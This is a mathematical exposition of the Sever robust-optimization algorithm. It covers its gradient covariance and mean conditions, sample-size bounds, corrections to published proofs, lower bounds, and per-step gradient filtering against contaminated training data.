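The loss-based filter of Haddock and colleagues works only if every clean loss is zero at the solution. Sever allows clean examples to disagree with the model, but limits how much their gradients may vary. Diakonikolas and colleagues state this as two conditions. Write F̄(w) for the clean objective. There must be a number σ and a good set A, containing at least (1 − ε)n of the n training examples, such that at every permitted w:

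1. the gradients of the examples in A have covariance at most σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, so their variance is at most σ² along every unit vector v (the covariance condition);
2. the average of these gradients is within σ√ε of the true gradient ∇F̄(w) (the mean condition).

These conditions apply to a fixed dataset, and probability is needed only to work out how large a random sample must be to satisfy them. Running the algorithm doesn't require knowing which examples are in A. A can exclude a few clean examples with extreme gradients, as long as these and the adversary's points together make up at most a fraction ε of the data.

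The covariance condition limits how much the clean gradients vary in any direction, so that their spread doesn't mask the outliers. The mean condition requires the average gradient of the good examples to be close to the gradient of the clean objective. Without it, Sever could find a point that is stationary for the good examples but far from stationary for the distribution they came from.

The tolerance σ√ε is roughly the farthest an adversary can move the average by only deleting clean points. Suppose the clean gradients have mean zero and variance σ² along v, and the adversary deletes a fraction ε of them. If the remaining gradients average m, the deleted ones must have averaged −m(1 − ε)/ε. The difference between these two averages contributes m²(1 − ε)/ε to the variance. This can't exceed σ², so m is at most σ√(ε/(1 − ε)). When ε is 1%, this bound is 0.1005σ and the tolerance is 0.1σ.

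### Why the conditions cover every w

In the earlier mean-estimation problem, the gradient of example i is w − xᵢ. Changing w shifts all the gradients by the same amount, so their covariance is the same at every w and the covariance condition needs checking at only one value. In most models, changing w affects each example's gradient differently.

The condition on the clean gradients needs to hold at every w, because Sever computes gradients at whichever w the base learner returns. The adversary influences that w, and it changes after every removal. A condition that held only at w*, the minimizer of the clean objective, would not help in the first round, when the outliers may have moved the model far from w*. The base learner also chooses w after seeing the data, so a result about the average gradient at a point fixed in advance doesn't apply to it.

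A single σ for the whole region can be wasteful, because in some models the gradients vary much more far from w* than close to it. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore also use a looser form, in which

σ₀ + σ₁‖w − w*‖

replaces σ in both conditions. The permitted spread is σ₀ at w* and grows in proportion to the distance from it. Sever still takes one number as input, so a user who knows that w* is within distance R of every permitted w could supply σ₀ + σ₁R.

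### Least squares

Linear regression shows where the growing term comes from. Suppose that y = w*·x + e, where the noise e is independent of the features x and has mean zero and variance ξ. Let u = w − w* be the error in the parameters. The prediction error w·x − y is then u·x − e, so the gradient of ½(w·x − y)² is

∇f(w) = (u·x − e)x.

Its projection onto v is (u·x − e)(v·x). Squaring this gives a cross term, −2e(u·x)(v·x)², which averages to zero because e has mean zero and is independent of x. That leaves

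E[(v·∇f(w))²] = ξE[(v·x)²] + E[(u·x)²(v·x)²].

To get the variance, one subtracts the square of the average projection, which can only make the result smaller.

The noise term is at most ξs² if the features satisfy E[(v·x)²] ≤ s² in every direction. The other term multiplies four feature values together, so a bound on second moments doesn't control it. Diakonikolas and colleagues also assume that E[(v·x)⁴] ≤ Cs⁴ for every v, with some constant C. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

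E[(u·x)²(v·x)²] ≤ √(E[(u·x)⁴] E[(v·x)⁴]) ≤ Cs⁴‖u‖²,

and the variance of the gradient along v is at most

ξs² + Cs⁴‖w − w*‖².

Its square root is at most s√ξ + √C s²‖w − w*‖. This is the looser form, with σ₀ = s√ξ and σ₁ = √C s². (Their own formula for the variance is four times as large because they leave the ½ out of the loss.)

If the features are independent standard Gaussians, the largest variance is exactly ξ + 2‖u‖². With noise of standard deviation 0.1, this variance is 0.01 at w* and 2.01 at a distance of 1. A single σ that covers that whole region must be about 1.4, although 0.1 would be enough at w*. The larger σ makes the filter about 14 times less sensitive near the solution than it could be.

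The fourth moments can be very large even when the second moments are modest. Suppose a feature equals 100 in one example out of 10,000 and zero in the rest, as the indicator of a rare word roughly does after rescaling to unit variance. Its second moment is 1 and its fourth moment is 10,000. If w is off by 1 along this feature, the gradients have a variance of about 10,000 along it. Leaving the rare examples out of the good set would remove this variance, but the true gradient along the feature is 1 and comes entirely from those examples. The average over the good set would be 0, and with ε at 1% the mean condition would then require a σ of at least 10.

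### Hinge and logistic losses

Classification losses avoid this difficulty because a badly misclassified example pulls on the model with limited force. The gradient of the hinge loss is either zero or −yx. The logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x))), has the gradient

−yx/(1 + exp(y(w·x))).

In both cases the gradient is x multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. With squared loss, the multiplier is the prediction error, which has no limit. For the hinge and logistic losses, therefore,

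E[(v·∇f(w))²] ≤ E[(v·x)²] ≤ s²

at every w. A bound on the second moments of the inputs is enough, and σ₁ is zero. For the rare feature, the variance is at most 1 however far w is from w*.

The mean condition is harder to establish here. Diakonikolas and colleagues write that it is unclear how to show that a sample of reasonable size satisfies it at every w, so they replace it with two requirements that are easier to prove. The average gradient of the good set must be close to the true gradient only at w*, and its average loss must be within σ₂√ε of the clean objective at every permitted w, for some constant σ₂. Average losses are easier to control than average gradients because a small change in w changes the hinge loss only slightly but can switch an example's gradient from zero to −yx. Since these losses are convex, closeness in value is enough for a guarantee about the final model's loss.

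Their theorems for the two losses also assume that not too many inputs lie close to any one hyperplane. This assumption lets the proof restrict w to a bounded region, but the covariance bound doesn't depend on the assumption. More recently, *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also assumes inputs with bounded covariance, and in one example it adds a similar hyperplane condition to remove the dependence on the size of w*.

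### How many examples are enough

Even at one fixed w, meeting the mean condition takes a fair amount of data. If the gradients have variance σ² in each of d directions, the average of n of them differs from the true gradient by about σ√(d/n). Keeping this error below σ√ε requires at least d/ε examples, or 10,000 for d = 100 and ε = 1%. Fewer are needed if most of the variance lies in a few directions. Gao and colleagues show that the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction then replaces d in this part of the error.

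Sever's conditions have to hold at every w, which takes more. Diakonikolas and colleagues suppose that no clean example's gradient is ever further than L from the true gradient, that these deviations change at a limited rate β as w moves, and that the true covariance is at most half of σ²I. They claim that both conditions then hold with high probability if n is at least of the order of

dL²/(εσ²),

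apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on β and the size of the permitted region.

The proof first fixes a parameter vector w and a direction v. The deviations projected onto v have size at most L, and the probability that their average differs from zero by more than about σ√ε is roughly exp(−nσ²ε/L²), up to a constant in the exponent. The proof then covers all directions and permitted parameter vectors with a fine grid. The number of grid points is exponential in d, so nσ²ε/L² must exceed d by some factor to make a failure at any of them unlikely. The bound β keeps the gradients from changing much between grid points.

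Gao and colleagues dispute this bound. In an appendix to their preprint, they write that the proof misapplies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of random numbers can stray from its expected value. Their corrected requirement is

dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴.

The extra term comes from the covariance condition, which concerns squared projections. These lie between 0 and L². Hoeffding's inequality uses only that range, so it requires n on the order of dL⁴/σ⁴ to keep their average within about σ² of its expected value at every grid point.

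With d = 100, L = 20σ and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the original bound is 100 × 400/0.01, or 4 million examples. The extra term adds 100 × 160,000, or 16 million, for a total of 20 million.

However, the extra term is probably unnecessary. The original proof cites a Chernoff bound at this step, and the multiplicative version of that bound also uses the squared projections' expected value, which is at most σ²/2 and far below their maximum of L². The probability that their sample average exceeds two-thirds of σ² is at most exp(−nσ²/(54L²)). The covariance condition therefore needs only about dL²/σ² examples, or 40,000 here, and the original figure of 4 million appears to stand. The conference version of the paper by Gao and colleagues has no appendix on the correction.

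Both bounds on the sample size grow quickly with the number of parameters, d, although Sever's error does not. If the gradients spread evenly in all directions, L is at least about σ√d, so the original bound is at least d²/ε. With ε = 0.01, that is a million examples for 100 parameters and 10 billion for 10,000.

For some problems L is infinite, so the bound gives no answer at all. Gao and colleagues give the example

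f(w) = −½x‖w‖²,

where x is a normally distributed number and w has length at most D. The gradient is −xw. Since x can be arbitrarily large, no finite L or β covers every example. The average loss, −½E[x]‖w‖², is nevertheless perfectly smooth, and it is bowl-shaped if E[x] is negative. They conclude that Sever's assumptions about individual losses are too strict.

The example counts against the sample-size result, but Sever's two conditions can still hold. The gradient at data point i differs from the true gradient by (E[x] − xᵢ)w. If the values of x in some set have roughly the right average and variance, that set satisfies both conditions at every w. An ordinary sample of on the order of 1/ε values of x would provide such a set, whatever the dimension.

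Least squares with Gaussian features also has an infinite L, and Diakonikolas and colleagues treat it separately. They leave out of the good set any example whose features are longer than about 2√d/ε^(1/4). To control the fourth moments of the rest, they estimate the share of examples beyond any threshold in any direction to within ε/d². A general theorem gives an accuracy of about √(d/n) for such shares, so n has to be of the order of d⁵/ε². The resulting requirements differ enormously:

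| Loss | Assumption on the clean data | Order of n, without logarithms | For d = 100, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | gradients within L of the true gradient | dL²/(εσ²) | 4 million if L = 20σ |
| Squared | bounded fourth moments of the features | d⁵/ε² | 100 trillion |
| Hinge or logistic | bounded second moments of the inputs | d/ε | 10,000 |

These sample sizes are sufficient for the proofs, but a smaller dataset may still satisfy the conditions. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on spam data with 4,137 training examples in 5,116 dimensions. In that many dimensions, even the bound for the hinge loss requires about 500,000 examples at 1% contamination.

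### One good set for all w, or one for each

Sever removes examples permanently. Its analysis keeps a running count of the good examples lost and the bad ones remaining, so the same examples must be good in every round. In an appendix, Diakonikolas and colleagues describe a per-step version that filters the full dataset again at every gradient step. This version needs only a good set A(w) at each w, which may change with w.

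A small example shows how the two requirements differ. Let w be a single number between 0 and 10, and suppose the clean data include ten groups, each 0.5% of the dataset. Group 1 has gradients of 18σ when w is between 0 and 1 and zero elsewhere, group 2 has gradients of 18σ when w is between 1 and 2 and zero elsewhere, and so on. The other clean gradients average zero and have a variance of σ²/2. An adversary controls a further 0.5% of the data, and ε is 1%.

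At each w, one of the ten groups has large gradients and raises the clean variance to about 2.1σ², which violates the covariance condition. The good set for that w can leave out this group and the adversary's points, which together are exactly 1% of the data. The variance then falls to σ²/2, and the average moves by 0.09σ, just within the permitted 0.1σ. So every w has a good set. A single set for all w would have to leave out most of every group, which is far more than ε allows.

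Gao and colleagues warn that without a single good set, Sever's loop might not converge. The loop would still end, but a filter with a tight enough variance limit could discard one clean group after another as w changed. They also note that a sample of about d/ε examples no longer guarantees a single good set. Their per-step algorithms work with samples of that size, and one of them needs good sets only at the points of a fine grid of parameter vectors.

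### Heavy tails and uneven variance

Heavy-tailed data can violate the covariance condition. In least squares, noise with infinite variance violates it even at w*, and features with an infinite fourth moment can violate it at every other w. Such features can look ordinary. Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, for example, is bell-shaped and has a variance of 2, but its fourth moment is infinite. The hinge and logistic losses tolerate these features because they require only that the features have finite second moments.

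Any finite dataset has a finite variance, so in practice heavy tails show up as a large σ. The theorem still applies if the mean condition also holds, but its error, of order σ√ε, may be too large to be useful.

Uneven variance in the clean gradients, which Diakonikolas and colleagues name as a limitation of Sever, can also make outliers harder to detect. Suppose the clean variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in all the rest. The covariance condition then requires σ² to be 100. Outliers that shift the average gradient by δ in one of the ordinary directions add a variance of about δ²/ε in that direction. If ε is 1% and the filter's limit is 12σ², or 1,200, the filter can miss them until δ reaches about 3.5. If the variance were 1 in every direction, the limit would be 12 and δ could reach only about 0.35. Rescaling the gradients to even out the variance would help, but the user would have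 to estimate the clean covariance from data that contain the outliers.

A user can check part of the assumption. If the gradients of the whole dataset have variance at most V in every direction at the fitted w, those of any subset containing a 1 − ε share of the data have variance at most V/(1 − ε). A small V therefore confirms the covariance condition at that w, but a large V could come from either outliers or the clean data. A user can't check the mean condition this way because the true gradient is unknown.

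Diakonikolas and colleagues report that the top singular value appeared to be small on the datasets they used. They expect Sever to perform best when the features have small covariance and predict the outcome well, for example when many roughly independent features each carry some of the signal. They suggest, among other things, training a neural network to produce such features on a dataset free of outliers, then using those features on other data from the same field.

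## Why the result is close to a stationary point

If the clean gradients satisfy the covariance and mean conditions at every permitted w, then with probability at least 9/10 Sever returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate stationary point of the clean objective F̄. Here γ is the error of the base learner, which finds a γ-approximate stationary point of the average loss over any set S it is given. The constant in O(σ√ε) does not depend on the number of parameters. The probability is only over the filter's random thresholds, because the two conditions concern a fixed dataset.

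Diakonikolas and colleagues first prove that each round removes, on average, at least as many outliers as clean points. They then show that the filter is unlikely to remove too many clean points before it stops. Finally, they show that low variance when the filter stops keeps the average gradient over S close to the true gradient ∇F̄(w).

In what follows, any example outside the good set A counts as an outlier, so there are at most εn outliers.

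### One round removes at least as many outliers as clean points

Suppose the average score over S is above 12σ² and S still contains at least two-thirds of the data. An example's chance of removal is its score divided by the highest score, so we only need to show that the outliers account for at least half of the total score.

S still contains at least half of A, because two-thirds of the data remain and few of them can be outliers. The variance over all of A is at most σ² along v, the top singular direction. Removing up to half of the points can at most double it, so the clean points left in S have variance at most 2σ² along v. But the scores measure distance from the average over S, which the outliers may have shifted. If m is the distance along v between the average of these clean points and the average over S, the clean points' average score is at most 2σ² + m².

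There are two cases.

1. **m is at least 2σ.** Then 2σ² is at most m²/2, and the clean points average at most 1.5m². Suppose S contains k clean points for every outlier. Deviations from the average over S must cancel, so the outliers' average lies km away on the other side, and their average score is at least k²m². Their total score is therefore at least k/1.5 times that of the clean points. With two-thirds of the data left and ε at most 1/33, k is at least 21, so the outliers hold at least 14 times as much of the total score as the clean points.
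2. **m is less than 2σ.** Then the clean points average less than 2σ² + 4σ² = 6σ². The average over all of S is above 12σ², so the clean points hold less than half of the total.

The constant 12 comes from the second case, as 2(2 + 4). The earlier example of estimating a mean, with outliers 12 units out, falls under this case because m is 1.2 and the clean points average 2.44. The first case requires extreme outliers, which would have to lie about 200σ from the average over S when ε is 1%.

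Besides the missing squares on σ, the printed proof has 3/2 instead of 2/3 for the share of A that survives.

### How many points the filter removes in total

A single unlucky threshold can still remove many clean points, so the proof follows one number through all the rounds:

D = (outliers still in S) + (clean points already removed).

Removing an outlier lowers D by one, and removing a clean point raises it by one. By the previous step, D does not increase on average in any round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so it is a supermartingale. If a supermartingale is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most 1/10.

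D starts at no more than εn, because S initially contains all the outliers and the filter has removed nothing. So with probability at least 9/10, D stays below 10εn. In that case, the filter removes fewer than 10εn clean points and at most εn outliers, for a total of at most 11εn examples. The 11ε in Rohatgi and Syrgkanis's check for whether to start again comes from this bound.

With 100,000 examples and ε at 1%, D starts at 1,000 at most. The filter removes at most 1,000 clean points in expectation, but the bound that holds with probability 9/10 is almost 10,000.

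Sever needs a single good set for all w because of this count. If a point could be clean in one round and an outlier in the next, D could rise without the filter removing anything.

### Low variance limits the remaining error

When the filter stops, the variance of the gradients over S is at most cσ² in every direction, with c = 12 in the proof. Let β now stand for the share of S that consists of outliers, and let Δ be the distance between the outliers' average gradient and the clean points' average gradient. Two groups whose averages lie Δ apart contribute β(1 − β)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. This can't exceed cσ², so

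Δ ≤ σ√(c/(β(1 − β))).

The outliers shift the average over S by βΔ, which is therefore at most

σ√(cβ/(1 − β)).

It doesn't matter how the adversary arranges the outliers or how many dimensions it has to work with.

Two smaller errors remain. The filter has removed some share α of the good set, and this can shift the clean average by up to σ√(α/(1 − α)), by the same argument that gave the tolerance in the mean condition. The average over all of A may also differ from the true gradient by σ√ε. Adding everything up, the average gradient over S is within

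σ√(cβ/(1 − β)) + σ√(α/(1 − α)) + σ√ε

of ∇F̄(w). Both β and α are at most a constant multiple of ε, so the sum is of order σ√ε. The base learner guarantees that no permitted move lowers the average loss over S at a rate faster than γ. Replacing that average gradient with ∇F̄(w) can change the rate by no more than the distance between them, which completes the proof.

For ε = 1%, the worst outcome that the 9/10 guarantee allows is that the filter removes 9% of the dataset, all of it clean, and leaves all the outliers. The three terms are then 0.37σ, 0.32σ and 0.10σ, and they total 0.78σ, or nearly 8σ√ε. If the filter removes almost no clean points, the second term is close to zero and the total is about 0.45σ.

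Diakonikolas and colleagues get a bound of the same order by a slightly different argument. They write δ for the distance to the true gradient and bound it by an expression that contains δ itself, δ ≤ C(σ√ε + δ√ε), where C is a constant. If C√ε ≤ 1/2, then δ ≤ 2Cσ√ε. In the printed version, they mix up sums and averages. They divide a sum over S by the size of A instead of the size of S, and they add δ² to a sum of squares where the term should be δ²/|S|, because δ is defined there as the length of a sum.

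The constants in published bounds can be much larger than necessary. For a limit of 24σ², Rohatgi and Syrgkanis prove that if S and A each contain at least a 1 − η share of the data, their average gradients differ by at most 3√48 × σ√(2η), or about 29σ√η. When η is 11%, this bound is 9.7σ. The calculation above, with 24 in place of 12, gives 0.83σ for the same difference.

### The largest contamination fraction the proof covers

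The first step assumes that at least two-thirds of the data remain, while the second allows the filter to remove up to 11εn examples. These are compatible only if 11ε is at most 1/3, so the argument works for ε up to 1/33, or about 3%. The conditions in the appendix allow any ε below 1/2, and the main theorem adds no further limit, although the results for convex losses require ε to be below an unspecified constant.

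The same proof still works when ε is above 1/33, or about 3%, but with a lower probability of success. With probability at least 1 − p, D stays below εn/p and the filter removes at most (1 + 1/p)εn examples. Some of the experiments and the example of estimating a mean use 10% contamination. At that level, p must be at least about 0.43 for this bound to be at most a third of the data, so the guaranteed chance of success is about 57%.

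Lowering weights instead of deleting examples would improve the guarantee by removing the randomness. In every round, the outliers lose at least as much weight as the clean points. The outliers' total weight is at most εn, so the total loss is at most 2εn. At least two-thirds of the weight therefore survives for any ε up to 1/6, and the guarantee holds with certainty instead of with probability 9/10.

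### Outliers that stay in the data

The theorem permits an error of order σ√ε, and an adversary can use that allowance. Take the example of the mean again, with its 9,000 clean points, but put the 1,000 outliers 5 units from the origin instead of 12. The fitted mean is now 0.5 on the first axis. The clean points have an average score of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 and the outliers score 4.5² = 20.25, so the average over all the data is

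0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 20.25 = 3.15.

This is well below 12, so the filter stops in the first round and keeps every outlier. The fit is off by 0.5, or about 1.6σ√ε. The clean gradient here is the fitted mean minus the true mean, so its length is also 0.5. The 10% contamination doesn't matter for the guarantee in this case because the filter has removed nothing, so only the last step of the proof applies. That step allows an error of up to √(12 × 0.1/0.9) = 1.15 from the outliers.

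An adversary who knows the limit can get close to that figure. Outliers at distance R from the origin produce a variance of 0.9 + 0.09R² along the first axis, which reaches the limit of 12 when R is 11.1. Just inside that distance, they shift the mean by 1.11 and the filter removes none of them. At distance 12, the filter would remove them all.

Some of this loss comes from setting the constant c higher than necessary. In the version with outliers at 5 units, the outliers account for 64% of the total score, so a filter with a lower limit would still remove more outliers than clean points on average. The proof also allows a lower limit. Its first step splits into two cases at m = 2σ, but choosing the split point to suit ε = 10% reduces c from 12 to about 4.9. The largest undetected shift in the example then falls from 1.11 to 0.66. No constant could reduce it to zero, for reasons that apply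 to every algorithm.

### From a small gradient to a small loss

A user usually cares about the loss of the model and not about the length of a gradient. For convex objectives, one implies the other. Write γ′ for the whole error in the theorem, γ + O(σ√ε), and w* for the best permitted parameters. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so

F̄(w*) ≥ F̄(w) + ∇F̄(w)·(w* − w) ≥ F̄(w) − γ′‖w* − w‖.

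The second inequality holds because moving from w towards w* is permitted, and no permitted move lowers F̄ by more than γ′ per unit distance. If every permitted w has length at most r, the distance from w to w* is at most 2r, so the excess loss, F̄(w) − F̄(w*), is at most 2rγ′. This bound is of order rσ√ε when the base learner is accurate.

The bound on the excess loss improves if F̄ is λ-strongly convex, meaning that its slope along any straight line increases by at least λ per unit of distance. From w to w*, the slope starts no lower than −γ′ and ends no higher than zero, so the distance is at most γ′/λ. Integrating the slope over that distance gives an excess loss of at most γ′²/(2λ). The outliers contribute a term of order εσ²/λ to this bound, which is proportional to ε instead of the √ε in the bound for objectives that are only convex.

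Least squares is strongly convex if the features vary in every direction, but the spread of its clean gradients, σ₀ + σ₁‖w − w*‖, grows with the distance from w*. Diakonikolas and colleagues handle this by running Sever several times. The first run uses a σ large enough for the whole region and returns a w within some distance of w*. The next run searches only the permitted w within that distance of the first result, where a smaller σ is enough. This repeats until the region stops shrinking.

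Suppose that σ₀ = 0.1, σ₁ = √2 and λ = 1, as for Gaussian features and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that every permitted w is within 1 of w*. At ε = 0.1%, the explicit bound above guarantees a distance from w* of at most 0.36 after the first run and 0.26 after the second, and further runs bring this limit down towards 0.07. At ε = 1%, the guaranteed region doesn't shrink. The theorem for repeated runs therefore requires λ to be at least a constant multiple of σ₁√ε. Since each run can fail with probability 1/10, a long series also needs a way to detect failures. Rohatgi and Syrgkanis include one in their repeated version, which restarts a run that has removed too much data.

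For linear regression, the final distance from w* is of order

(√(ξε) + ε)/λ,

where ξ is the variance of the noise and λ is the smallest second moment of the features in any direction. With noise of variance 1 and λ fixed, this is the √ε rate that the paper advertises.

Support vector machines have a worse rate, the fourth root of ε, because the length of the best w may have no useful bound. The excess loss from the outliers grows in proportion to r√ε, so the proof restricts the search to parameter vectors of length at most r. If the best w is longer than that, one can shorten it to length r without changing its direction. The hinge loss then increases only for inputs within 1/r of the dividing hyperplane, and by at most 2 for each. Sever's hyperplane assumption limits the share of such inputs to the order of 1/r. The total cost is of order

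r√ε + 1/r,

and the two terms balance at r = ε^(−1/4), where each equals ε^(1/4). At ε = 1%, that is 0.32, compared with 0.1 for √ε, and halving it would require 16 times less contamination. If the user knows that the best w is short, the second term disappears and the rate returns to √ε.

| Clean objective | Further assumption | Error due to outliers, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Any differentiable loss | none | stationary to within σ√ε |
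| Convex | permitted w have length at most r | excess loss rσ√ε |
| λ-strongly convex | same σ at every w | excess loss εσ²/λ, distance σ√ε/λ |
| Squared loss | features vary in every direction and have bounded fourth moments, noise variance 1 | distance √ε |
| Hinge loss | few inputs near any hyperplane | excess loss ε^(1/4) |
| Logistic loss | few inputs near any hyperplane | excess loss ε^(1/4)√log(1/ε) |

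### Objectives that are not convex

The theorem also covers neural networks with differentiable losses, provided their clean gradients satisfy the two conditions. But we can infer much less about a network's loss from a small gradient. Sever's guarantee allows the point to be a poor local minimum or a saddle point, where the objective rises in some directions and falls in others.

An adversary can even arrange for training to end at a saddle point of the clean objective. Consider a model with two parameters, a and b, that predicts the same number, ab, for every example, with loss ½(ab − y)². This is about the simplest possible network with two layers. The gradient is

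((ab − y)b, (ab − y)a),

and at a = b = 0 it is zero for every example, whatever its y. Suppose that every clean example has y = 1. The origin is then a saddle point of the clean objective, since the loss falls if a and b grow together and rises if they grow with opposite signs.

Suppose an adversary sets y = −99 for 1% of the examples, so that the average of y is zero. The average loss becomes ½(ab)² plus a constant, which is minimized when ab = 0, and gradient descent from a = b = 1 approaches the origin. All the gradients shrink along the way, including those of the outliers, so after enough training their variance falls below any positive limit. The filter then removes nothing, and Sever returns a model that predicts about 0 when the right answer is 1. The theorem still holds, because the origin is a stationary point of the clean objective.

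The theorem's limit on movement also applies only locally. In this example, a small step away from the origin and another round of training on clean data would reach the right answer, but Sever's loop does not include such a step. Methods that robustly estimate second derivatives as well as gradients can rule out saddle points, though not poor local minima.

### Why no algorithm can do much better

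Under the covariance condition alone, the order σ√ε is the best possible. Gao and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for convex objectives using the one-parameter loss f(w) = −wx, where w lies between −D and D. The gradient is −x, so the best choice is w = D if x is positive on average and w = −D if it is negative.

The printed proof compares a distribution in which x is positive on average with a symmetric one. This doesn't establish the bound, because w = D is optimal for both. Under the symmetric distribution, x averages zero, so every w has the same expected loss. Comparing the first distribution with its mirror image repairs the proof.

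In the first distribution, x is 0 with probability 1 − ε and σ/√ε with probability ε. Its average is σ√ε and its variance is just under σ². The second distribution is the mirror image, with a rare value of −σ/√ε and an average of −σ√ε. For σ = 1 and ε = 1%, 99% of the examples have x = 0, and the other 1% have x = 10 in the first distribution and x = −10 in the second. An adversary can reverse the signs of half of these rare examples. Either way, 0.5% of the examples are then at 10 and 0.5% at −10. The two datasets look the same apart from chance variation in the number of rare examples, which the adversary can correct for with the unused half of its budget.

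An algorithm must therefore give the same answer w in both situations. Its excess loss is (D − w)σ√ε in the first and (D + w)σ√ε in the second. These add up to 2Dσ√ε, so at least one of them is Dσ√ε or more. The same limit applies to stationarity. If w is below D, a permitted move lowers the first objective at a rate of σ√ε, and if w is above −D, a permitted move lowers the second at the same rate. For the strongly convex loss ½(w − x)², the same two distributions have minimizers 2σ√ε apart. Any answer is at least σ√ε from one of them, so its excess loss for that distribution is at least εσ²/2, which matches the rate for strongly convex objectives.

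Gao and colleagues also show that a further error of order Dσ√(d/n) is unavoidable even without an adversary. In their example, each of the d gradient coordinates is +σ or −σ with almost equal probability, and its mean is only σ/√n from zero. With n examples, no algorithm can reliably determine the signs of most of these means. Their algorithms achieve an error equal to the sum of the two terms, up to logarithmic factors.

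In the construction with rare values, the whole average comes from a fraction ε of the examples, each 1/√ε standard deviations out. If the clean gradients had thinner tails, such a small group could contribute less to the average, which suggests that a better rate would be possible. If the fourth moment of the gradients is at most σ⁴ in every direction, a value that occurs with probability ε can be at most σ/ε^(1/4), so it contributes at most σε^(3/4) to the average. For gradients with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and a known covariance of σ²I, Diakonikolas and Kane give a limit of order σε√log(1/ε), and for exactly Gaussian data it is σε. When ε is 1%, these limits, ignoring constants, are 0.032σ, 0.021σ and 0.01σ, compared with 0.1σ under bounded covariance.

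Sever could not get its error below √ε, where ε is the fraction of outliers, merely by lowering its filter's limit on variance. When ε is 1%, outliers that shift the average by 0.021σ increase the variance by only about 0.046σ². To detect that increase, a filter would have to know the clean variance in every direction to within a few percent, but Sever has only an upper bound. Diakonikolas and colleagues wrote in 2019 that every known method with an error below √ε needed either strong assumptions, such as Gaussian data, or heavy computation, such as sum-of-squares optimization, which solves very large convex programs built from the higher moments of the data. Because Sever's error rate is determined by its filter, they expected any improvement to come from better mean-estimation algorithms.

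## Filtering at every gradient step

Sever filters gradients only after the base learner has finished, but a robust estimate of the average gradient is useful at any w. Per-step filtering computes one at every step of gradient descent. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of all n training examples at the current parameters wₜ.
2. Filter these gradients and take the average g̃ₜ of the rest.
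3. Set wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηg̃ₜ, where η is the step size. If this point isn't permitted, use the nearest permitted one instead.

Diakonikolas and colleagues describe this method in an appendix as a conceptually simpler form of their main idea. Prasad and colleagues independently developed a similar method.

If the clean gradients satisfy the covariance and mean conditions at wₜ, then g̃ₜ is within some distance B of the true gradient, where B is of order σ√ε. The errors from successive steps don't add up. If the clean objective F̄ is convex and no two permitted points are more than D apart, then

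F̄(wₜ) − F̄(w*) ≤ ∇F̄(wₜ)·(wₜ − w*) ≤ g̃ₜ·(wₜ − w*) + BD.

The standard analysis of gradient descent gives an upper bound on the average of g̃ₜ·(wₜ − w*) over all steps, and this bound approaches zero with enough sufficiently small steps. The average of the points wₜ therefore has an excess loss of at most about BD, the same order as Sever's. For nonconvex objectives, the method finds a point stationary to within order σ√ε.

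### Compared with fitting first

Per-step filtering works with any robust estimator of a mean but requires gradient descent, whereas Sever works with any base learner. Diakonikolas and colleagues found the freedom to choose the base learner more useful, because it let them use optimized libraries for linear regression and support vector machines.

They also preferred Sever because it is faster. Stochastic gradient descent uses only a few examples at each step, while per-step filtering needs the gradients of the whole dataset every time. With 100,000 examples, one fit of 10,000 steps with batches of 100 computes a million gradients. Sever with four such fits computes 4.4 million, including those for the filter, while per-step filtering over 10,000 steps computes a billion. The gap is much smaller if the base learner already uses every example at every step.

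Filtering small batches would take less computation, but a small batch doesn't contain enough information in high dimensions. If clean Gaussian gradients have variance σ² in each of 10,000 directions, a batch of 100 will have a variance of about 120σ² in its top singular direction by chance. A filter with a limit of 12σ² would start deleting clean gradients. The batch would need more than about 1,600 examples for clean data to pass.

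Per-step filtering also doesn't carry its removals over to the next step, so it has to find the same outliers again each time. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, changing w shifts all gradients equally, so each step repeats the same work. The advantage is that a clean example removed at one step returns at the next, which is why a separate good set for each w is enough, as in the earlier example with ten groups of clean gradients.

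A random threshold is risky when the filter runs thousands of times. If each estimate failed with probability 1/10, about 100 out of 1,000 steps would use a bad gradient. Gao and colleagues avoid this by requiring a deterministic estimator, such as a filter that lowers the weights of data points.

Early filtering can also lead to a better solution when the objective is not convex. In the earlier two-parameter model, where y is 1 for clean examples and −99 for the outliers that make up 1% of the data, Sever starts at a = b = 1 but ends at the origin. At the starting point, the clean gradients are zero and each outlier's gradient is (100, 100), so the variance in that direction is 198. With σ = 1 and a limit of 12, per-step filtering removes the outliers immediately and the model stays at the right answer. But if training starts at a = b = 0.2, the variance is only about 8, so the filter keeps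 the outliers and the model goes to the origin.

### Fewer examples for convex objectives

Diakonikolas and colleagues gave no sample size for per-step filtering and no bound on its excess loss. Gao and colleagues provide both for convex objectives. Their algorithms achieve an excess loss of order

Dσ(√ε + √(d/n)),

apart from logarithmic factors in the second term. This matches the lower bound described earlier. With d = 100 parameters and ε = 1%, the two terms are equal at n = d/ε, or 10,000 examples. Beyond that, more data reduces only the smaller term. Sever's original bound required 4 million in the earlier example.

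The main algorithm estimates gradients only at the points of a fine grid. Suppose the gradient of F̄ changes by at most M per unit of distance. The grid is fine enough that every permitted w has a grid point w′ within

ρ = σ√ε/M.

At each step, the algorithm finds the grid point w′ nearest to wₜ, filters the gradients at w′, and uses the average of the remaining gradients to move wₜ. The filter's error is of order σ√ε, and using w′ in place of wₜ adds at most Mρ = σ√ε.

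The proof then only has to establish good sets at a finite number of grid points. With d = 100, D = 1, M = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 1%, ρ is 0.1 and the grid has on the order of 10²⁰⁰ points. But robust mean estimation needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the allowed chance of failure. To cover N grid points, p must be about N times smaller, which adds ln N to the requirement. Here ln N is about 460, or 4.6 per parameter, so the grid adds only a logarithmic factor to d/ε.

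The program doesn't need to store the grid, because it can find the nearest point by rounding each parameter to a multiple of ρ/√d (0.01 in this example). This takes on the order of d operations.

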